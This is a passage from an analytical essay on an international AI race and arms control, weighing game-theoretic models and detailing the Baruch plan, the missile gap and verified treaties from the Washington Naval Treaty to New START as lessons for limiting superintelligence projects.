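But the comparison with nuclear weapons is partly misleading, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, while sabotage under MAIM has to come before the harm, in peacetime, on the basis of intelligence that may be wrong. States would have to discover a secret project in time, as they would under an agreement, and also judge how close it is to success. The victim might see sabotage as the start of a war. The threat could also create a new security dilemma, since a country that hides or fortifies its data centres against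 sabotage looks as if it is preparing a breakout. MAIM might therefore be more useful as a penalty for breaking an agreed limit than as a replacement for one. An agreement could at least specify what counts as a dangerous project.

A third group thinks that racing defeats its own purpose. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions that might motivate an American race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to go to war first. Haste makes it more likely that the winner loses control of the AI. A government that won and kept control would hold so much power that liberal democracy at home might not survive. They therefore describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", which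 has the same structure as the stag hunt, and consider cooperation achievable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The argument is strong against anyone who believes superintelligence is both near and decisive, but weaker against leaders who expect a long competition in useful software or think the chance of losing control is small. With the payoffs used earlier, a leader who puts the risk of disaster at 2% is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Scientists could change that leader's view with better evidence of the risk, which might do more for restraint than appeals to goodwill. Even in a trust dilemma, cooperation is only one of two stable outcomes, and in the models above a lack of trust can lead to the other.

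Talk of a race may help bring one about. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could encourage countries to cut corners on safety and stop talking to each other, even if no real race had begun. Such talk could be decisive in a stag hunt, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, but it changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway. When House Speaker Mike Johnson says that regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, Chinese officials can reasonably take it as a sign that the United States will not slow down. But the chips, money and military interest that make a race plausible would remain even if leaders stopped talking about one. An honest warning about a real rival can also be useful, so leaders would do better to describe the other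 side accurately than to avoid the subject.

### Leaders who bargain at home as well

All these models treat a state as a single player. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes leaders as playing a "two-level game", in which they negotiate with a foreign government and with their own supporters, legislators and interest groups at the same time. Each leader can accept only deals that enough people at home would approve, so agreement is possible only where the two sets of acceptable deals overlap.

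Domestic limits can help a leader in a negotiation. An American president can tell China that a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which would never accept weak inspections. Xi Jinping faces no such vote, but he has to consider the army and the party, and inspectors in Chinese data centres might worry both. If both leaders are too constrained, however, there is no deal that both can accept.

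A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. A president who signs a limit that China then breaks will look naive, and opponents will say so at the next election. The damage from a reckless race may come years later, under a successor, and the president can blame China for it. The president therefore faces something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the country may be in a stag hunt. This gives people a reason to doubt even competent, well-meaning leaders.

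Coe and Vaynman think scholars have overrated domestic politics as an obstacle to agreements. They argue that hawks can block agreements mainly because adequate inspection is so often unsafe, and that even those who want military superiority should prefer to spend less to get it. If so, a better method of inspection would weaken opposition at home and abroad. That seems plausible for sceptics who mainly worry about cheating, but less so for companies that would lose business under a limit, or for politicians who gain votes by being tough on China.

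Leaders can avoid part of the domestic bargaining by making agreements that need no legislative approval. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting did not need a Senate vote. This made it easier to reach, but a later president could also abandon it without a vote.

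## The early nuclear arms race

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on international control of atomic energy and failed. In 1957 Americans began to fear a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The two episodes went wrong for different reasons, though people often cite the nuclear arms race as proof that rivalry defeats cooperation.

### The plan for an atomic authority

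In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. A board of technical advisers wrote most of the committee's report. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, led the board, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

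The first steps in making nuclear material are the same for a power station and for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant has to guess what its owners intend to do later. The board therefore concluded that inspection alone would never be enough. It proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all uranium and thorium and do all the dangerous work itself. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

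Countries could still do research and run power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing is not technically possible, though scientists at the time believed it would work.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, Acheson saw the scheme mainly as a way to warn other countries early enough to respond if one began to make bombs.

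The transition was harder to design, because only the United States had bombs. The board preferred to leave the details to negotiators, fearing that safeguards against Soviet bad faith would make the plan look insulting. Acheson's committee overruled it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger, because it had kept its large armies while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. In the final version, the United States would hand over information and plants in stages and its bombs last. The report set no date for the United States to stop making new bombs.

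### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and made two changes to its proposals that mattered a great deal to the Soviets.

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters so that no great power could shield itself from punishment. He told the commission that punishment lay "at the very heart" of the security system. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable, quoted Baruch's list of offences, which included possessing a bomb, separating material for one and interfering with the Authority's work.

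He also insisted on starting with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. The board had wanted an early survey too, because the Authority would need to know where the uranium was. But the United States would learn Soviet secrets at this stage while giving up little, and could then abandon the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared it to a card game in which Washington asked to see the Soviets' only two cards before deciding whether to play. Wallace's two cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium.

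Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Survey of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Handed over in the last stage | Destroyed once the Authority is established | Destroyed within three months of the treaty |
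| **Dangerous plants** | Run by the Authority | Owned or managed by the Authority | Left to national governments |
| **Penalties** | Largely left open | International, with no veto | National laws, with the veto kept for UN action |

Each government asked the other to take the risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had shown they could detect a secret Soviet programme.

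In a telegram, the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous". He considered inspection the basic issue and thought Gromyko was avoiding it. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

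Soviet leaders changed their public position that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international control and inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. But Wu found that in later talks the Soviets accepted only periodic visits to plants that governments had declared, and offered almost nothing on plants that a government might hide.

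### The vote

The commission approved the American plan in principle on 20 December 1946. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that the vote was 10 to 0, with Poland abstaining, after Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. On 30 December the commission adopted its full report to the Security Council by 10 votes, with both the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

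According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the control system did not clearly come under the Security Council, that the passage on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. He had raised the same points in June.

Truman was more cheerful about the result, which he called a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The ten countries that voted for it were not building a rival bomb, so an agreement without the Soviet Union would have been nearly worthless. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

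### Three explanations of the failure

Some critics think the Americans wasted a real chance for an agreement. Wu argues that they relied too heavily on a technical scheme and gave too little thought to what the Soviets needed. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. The criticism of his diplomacy is convincing, but it doesn't show that Stalin would have accepted better terms.

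Others believe that the Americans made the offer expecting, or even wanting, a refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who describes Baruch's plan as a propaganda ploy. They themselves think that the American government had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept talking so that the Soviets would get the blame. The Soviets also used the talks for propaganda and hoped to learn about the American programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

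The American documents support a less cynical version of this account. *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official collection of diplomatic papers, includes a *Memorandum of Conversation* by John Hancock, one of Baruch's aides, who spoke with Oppenheimer on 5 April 1946. According to Hancock, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the Russian one but advised making an "honorable proposal" to find out whether the Soviets had the will to cooperate. If Hancock recorded him correctly, Oppenheimer, one of the plan's main authors, doubted that it could work with the Soviet Union as it was and meant the offer as an honest test.

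The third view is that no American offer would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway thinks the cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully, but not that they considered an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko had defended Soviet policy himself, so his recollection is weaker evidence than the programme. But the programme shows only what Stalin did while the United States kept its monopoly.

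Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one would probably have changed nothing. The problem of inspection was among the hardest to remove. Enough access to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, and the Soviets had reason to worry about that because American generals including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons.

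American overconfidence was another cause, because officials who expected a long monopoly saw little urgency in giving it up. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. According to a joke in Washington, the Soviets couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. But Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

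Distrust therefore prevented an agreement, in that neither government would expose itself first and nobody found a transition that protected both. But trust might not have been enough to produce one. If Stalin wanted the bomb for power as well as protection, he might have refused even an American government he trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have led to a different outcome. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The failure of 1946 is one example of how such talks can break down, and one example is too few to tell how often they do. The same two governments later signed agreements limiting nuclear weapons.

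### How many bombs

The American government has since declassified the size of its stockpile. The Soviet figures are estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |
| 1967, the American peak | 31,255 | about 8,000 |

Most of the growth in nuclear arsenals before 1960 had little to do with false beliefs. The Soviet Union really had tested a bomb, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, persuaded Congress to pay for many more weapons plants. American leaders also saw nuclear weapons as a cheap way to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet armies. Mistaken estimates had more influence on the next stage of the race, when both countries built missiles to carry the warheads.

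### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. The launch of Sputnik in October made the achievement obvious. American intelligence agencies then had to predict how many ICBMs the Soviets would build. Their joint forecasts, the National Intelligence Estimates, are now declassified.

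| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The final figure was still too high. The Soviet Union had only four operational launchers, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, plus the pads at its test range. Its first ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders built few of them while they waited for a better model. They put more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

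American analysts had very little evidence. U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force since their flights began in 1956, but they had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. Without sightings, analysts based their early forecasts largely on what Soviet factories could produce if the government made missiles a priority. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, argued for high estimates, while the Army and Navy argued for much lower ones.

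Satellites largely settled the matter. The first successful spy satellite, part of a secret programme called Corona, returned its film in August 1960 and covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Over the next year, more missions photographed enough of the likely sites to rule out a large hidden force. The September 1961 estimate attributed the sharp reduction to new information.

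### Who gained from the gap

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Exaggerating his arsenal gave him more weight in disputes such as the one over Berlin, and it cost less than building a real one.

The missile gap was also useful in American politics. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. Senator John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the country fall behind, and repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower privately doubted that the gap existed, but he could not publish the U-2 photographs without admitting to the flights. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said the missile gap showed every sign of being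 a fiction.

Official estimates still predicted a large Soviet force until the middle of 1961, and a senator who believed them had a duty to raise the alarm, so it would be unfair to call all this deceit. Kennedy received intelligence briefings as a candidate, but historians disagree about how clearly the briefings contradicted him.

Kennedy's administration found it awkward to admit that there was no missile gap. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters so off the record, and the White House hurried to play down the remark when it reached the newspapers. In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union, listing some 600 heavy bombers, six submarines carrying 96 missiles, and dozens of ICBMs.

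### What the Americans built

After Sputnik, Eisenhower sped up existing missile programmes and agreed to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for enough factory capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines with 656 Polaris missiles.

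In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately. He said the build-up had been reasonable at the time, because a defence secretary had to prepare for what the Soviets might do.

The false belief in a missile gap helped start the build-up but cannot fully explain it, because much of the construction went ahead after satellites had disproved the gap. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian scholar Desmond Ball argued that the administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles largely as a compromise with the Air Force and Congress, which wanted more. By then the programmes had money, factories and supporters.

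The build-up also affected the Soviet Union, and the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead helped to create a real one. After Gilpatric exposed Khrushchev's bluff, Soviet inferiority was public knowledge. Many historians think this was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, along with his wish to protect the Cuban government. The Soviets then built ICBMs quickly, and by the early 1970s they had more than the United States.

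Unlike Baruch and Gromyko, who in 1946 could not find an arrangement both would accept, American leaders in the late 1950s needed to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they could learn this from satellite photographs without Soviet consent. Americans could also overestimate a rival in AI, since more of them believe that China leads than that the United States does, contrary to the usual measures.

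American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union. They expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that after the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were more often too low than too high. He used this to argue against the idea that exaggerated fears drove the whole competition. The missile gap shows that a false belief can speed up a race, but Wohlstetter's figures are a good reason not to assume that this usually happens.

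### Whether the build-up kept the peace

Defenders of the American build-up point out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. In a 1986 essay, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 "the long peace" and partly credited nuclear weapons, because they made the destruction a major war would bring impossible to ignore. On this view, international control in 1946 might have been dangerous. It would have removed the main American counterweight to the Soviet army, and its breakdown could have set off a rush to rearm during a crisis.

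The missile programmes of the 1960s may have made war less likely, even though the missile-gap scare that accelerated them was false. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Wohlstetter warned that bombers parked at a few known bases might tempt an enemy to destroy them in a surprise attack. Missiles in underground silos or on submarines at sea are much harder to destroy. Once both sides had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, neither could hope to win by striking first.

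The argument for deterrence is strongest for submarines and silos, and much weaker for a stockpile of 31,255 warheads. A country needs enough surviving weapons to make an attack on it suicidal, but additional weapons add little. The build-up also created dangers, above all in the Cuban missile crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to the war their weapons were meant to prevent.

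The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the superpowers from fighting even without nuclear weapons. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, because there was only one Cold War and both sides had nuclear weapons for most of it.

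## Arms limits that were checked, and how long they lasted

Rival powers agreed to limit their weapons both before and after the failure of 1946. They limited their battleships in 1922, and from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a series of limits on nuclear missiles. The scope of each agreement depended largely on what each side could see of the other's forces.

### Battleships

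After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates in his opening speech by listing the ships each of the three should scrap, starting with 30 American ones. The three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922.

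The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could have 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, no country could start building new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years. Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 10:6, so Hughes held firm. Japan accepted 10:6, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

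The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard full of workers and with money from a published budget, so foreign naval officers posted to embassies could count the ships. Governments also had to tell each other when they began and finished a replacement ship, and how big it was. Lying about a ship's size was easier than hiding the ship. Italy built several cruisers well over the limit of 10,000 tons per ship, and the British got good evidence of this only in 1936, when one of the cruisers put into Gibraltar for repairs.

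Competition moved to ships that the treaty left uncapped. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit destroyers or submarines. The signatories were soon building cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 broke down over the issue, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on totals for the smaller ships until they met in London in 1930.

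Many Japanese naval officers considered the ratio an insult, and the London treaty made them angrier. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that helped hide its true size from the Americans. Japan had exceeded some of the limits on individual ships while the treaty lasted, but it did not try to build a secret fleet, and its notice gave its rivals two years to prepare.

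### Missile silos

Limits on nuclear missiles became possible once each superpower could observe the other's missile bases without permission. By the late 1960s, both had satellites that could photograph them. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts its "national technical means".

In Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and, by American count, the Soviet Union had 1,618, including those under construction. The Americans accepted the lower number because they had more bombers and warheads.

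Both agreements allowed each side to check the other by national technical means, such as satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything to prevent verification. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American spy plane 12 years earlier, was now promising to leave American spy satellites alone. A joint commission met in private to discuss possible breaches.

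The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. Digging a silo takes many months and leaves a large hole, but a satellite cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. So the competition moved again, this time to warheads. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. The American submarine-launched Poseidon missile typically carried ten. Both countries added thousands of warheads in this way while staying within the launcher limits.

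National technical means revealed one serious violation in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union tore it down.

### A whole class of missiles

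President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not have verified the ban, because the Soviet SS-20, the missile that worried Western Europe most, travelled on a large truck that its crew could hide in a forest or a shed. The treaty therefore relied on each side's inspectors visiting the other's sites, which is called on-site inspection.

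The two governments began by declaring how many of the banned missiles and launchers they had and where they kept them. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites to check those declarations, which was called baseline inspection. Then they watched the other side's crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared or former sites, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end.

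Each side also watched the gates of one of the other's missile factories to make sure it wasn't building replacements. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and a Soviet team lived in Utah. The Votkinsk plant had made SS-20s and was still making a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose lowest stage looked very similar to the SS-20's. The Americans could measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, X-ray some of the containers and have a few of them opened each year. They did not need to see inside the factory, because a finished missile could leave only through the gate.

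These inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. American intelligence officials later said they believed Russia had developed the missile through tests that each looked legal, first firing it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one.

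Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with a missile-defence site in Romania whose launchers could fire cruise missiles. NATO allies accepted the American evidence, but Washington never published most of it, so outsiders had to decide whom to believe. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, partly because China, which had never been a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

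Even if inspections had continued, the team at Votkinsk would probably not have noticed the violation, because another company developed the 9M729 in a different city.

### New START and one of its inspections

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The limit on the total made it harder for either side to quickly exceed the deployed limits, because neither could keep hundreds of empty launchers ready to load.

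Under START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, both sides counted launchers and assumed that every missile of a type carried the same number of warheads, which could make the total far too high. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) points out that START I's rules credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, although the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. It still counted each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber might be able to carry 16 to 20, because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and an inspector would have found nothing to count.

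Every six months the two governments exchanged updated figures. Each missile had an identifying mark, usually a serial number, and each side had to notify the other when it moved one. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that a missile found anywhere other than its listed location would be a violation. So neither country could safely keep even one undeclared spare, because a single photograph might expose it.

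Inspectors could make 18 visits a year. Eight were to places with only non-deployed equipment, such as storage depots. The other ten were to active bases, and an American visit to a Russian missile base went roughly like this:

1. The Americans gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors was coming, but not which base it would visit.
2. After landing in Russia, the team named the base. The Russians then had to stop moving missiles there, so that nobody could drive an illegal one away.
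3. At the base, Russian officers handed over a list of the number of warheads on each missile.
4. Only then did the team choose a missile.
5. A Russian crew exposed the top of the missile, where each warhead sits inside a cone called a re-entry vehicle, which protects it on the way down. The crew could put covers over the cones to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.
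6. The inspectors compared the count with the list and wrote a report. If the numbers differed, a joint commission took up the matter.

The check depended mainly on the order of the third and fourth steps, because the Russians had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would open. The covers dealt with the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the inspectors learned little beyond whether the number was right.

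The two sides relied on sampling and never tried to count all the warheads. If a share *f* of a country's missiles carried illegal extra warheads, and inspectors opened one missile at random on each of *n* visits, their chance of finding at least one illegal missile would be 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year (10 visits) | Chance of discovery in three years (30 visits) |
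|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% |

The real chances would have been somewhat lower, because some of the ten visits were to bomber bases. Even so, inspectors would probably have caught a government within a year if it had overloaded a fifth of its missiles, though they might never have caught one that overloaded a handful. Missing a few extra warheads was acceptable because they would not alter the balance between two countries that each had about 1,500. The same inspections would not be enough for a weapon that could be decisive even if a country hid only one.

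The new system allowed 18 visits, compared with 28 under START I, but the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that there were also fewer Russian sites to inspect, about 35, down from about 70. Russia refused to let Americans return to the factory gate at Votkinsk. Instead, it had to give 48 hours' warning before a missile left the plant, so that satellites could follow it.

By October of New START's second year, the Americans had made 14 of the 18 inspection visits they were allowed and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. After 328 visits, inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty, though it promised to stay within the limits. From then on the Americans had to rely on satellites, which cannot count warheads inside a missile.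 The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a disarmament treaty with checks can include almost every country. It has been in force since 1997, and its 193 parties may not make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body in The Hague, checks that they comply.

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare its stocks and the factories that had made them. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent between them, most of it Russian or American. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were running and confirmed what went in. Russia and the United States missed both the original 2007 deadline and the latest extension allowed, 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The work was expensive,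 and many Americans objected to burning nerve agent near their homes. Inspectors could see that the two governments were late, and the delays alarmed other countries much less than hiding the weapons would have.

Many ordinary products use chemicals that could also go into weapons, so the convention covers civilian industry as well. Companies report their production of listed chemicals, and inspectors visit some of the plants every year.

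The convention provides a stronger measure for finding hidden weapons, the challenge inspection. Any party can demand a visit to any place in another party's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country may cover equipment or shut down computers to protect unrelated secrets, but it must then answer the inspectors' question some other way.

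No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish or malicious, and it may have to reveal how it got its information. It may also expect a challenge in return. Supporters of the convention hope that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, but a threat that nobody has carried out in almost 30 years can't be very frightening. The destruction of declared stocks is well documented, but Syria didn't declare everything it had, and other countries may not have either.

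### How the limits ended

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Expired, though both sides broadly kept to it until the United States abandoned the limits in 1986 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a violation |
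| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997–present | |

The limits that ended lasted between five and 31 years. In each case a party stopped wanting the limit, and either said so or broke it and was caught. None ended with a party secretly building up its weapons to gain superiority, the danger that opponents of arms control raise most often. That may be because these limits covered things that were hard to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, has a much worse record.

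Inspection could give governments time to react when a treaty failed, although it could not keep an unwilling one in the treaty. For battleships and missiles, a few years or even months were enough time to react.

### Whether the treaties changed anything

A treaty may also last because it was easy to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that punishment is rarely needed. Downs and colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more punishment it takes to prevent this. A good record with shallow treaties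 is therefore weak evidence that deep ones would last.

The objection fits the condition for lasting restraint in repeated games, δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). In a shallow treaty, the payoff from cheating, T, is barely higher than the payoff from restraint, R, so the right-hand side is close to zero and even an impatient state that expects slow detection will comply.

Several of these agreements seem to have required little that the countries were not already doing. The United States had stopped adding missile silos in 1967, five years before SALT I froze their number. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. In March 2012, Russia declared 1,492 deployed warheads under New START, already below the limit of 1,550 that would take effect in 2018.

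The later figures for New START fit the objection less well. Russia's declared total of deployed warheads rose to 1,796 in September 2016, which was still legal, and then fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. Replacing old missiles with new ones caused part of the rise and fall. But Russia evidently could have deployed more warheads than the treaty allowed, and it reduced the number on time even though its relations with the United States were very poor.

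INF is the hardest case for Downs and colleagues, because nothing suggests that the Soviet Union would have done what it did without a treaty. It destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including 654 SS-20s that were nearly new. It also gave up a shorter-range missile, the SS-23, over the objections of its generals, who maintained that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover. And it let American inspectors live beside a missile factory, after treating inspection as espionage for four decades.

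One good reply is that the banned missiles carried only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, and that other missiles, on submarines or in silos, could hit the same targets. The INF treaty was therefore deep only for the missiles it covered, not for the nuclear balance as a whole. Another good reply is that Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, so restraint had already become easier to accept when he signed. On this account, the treaty was more a result of a change in policy than its cause, and it did not stop a later Russian government that wanted the missiles back.

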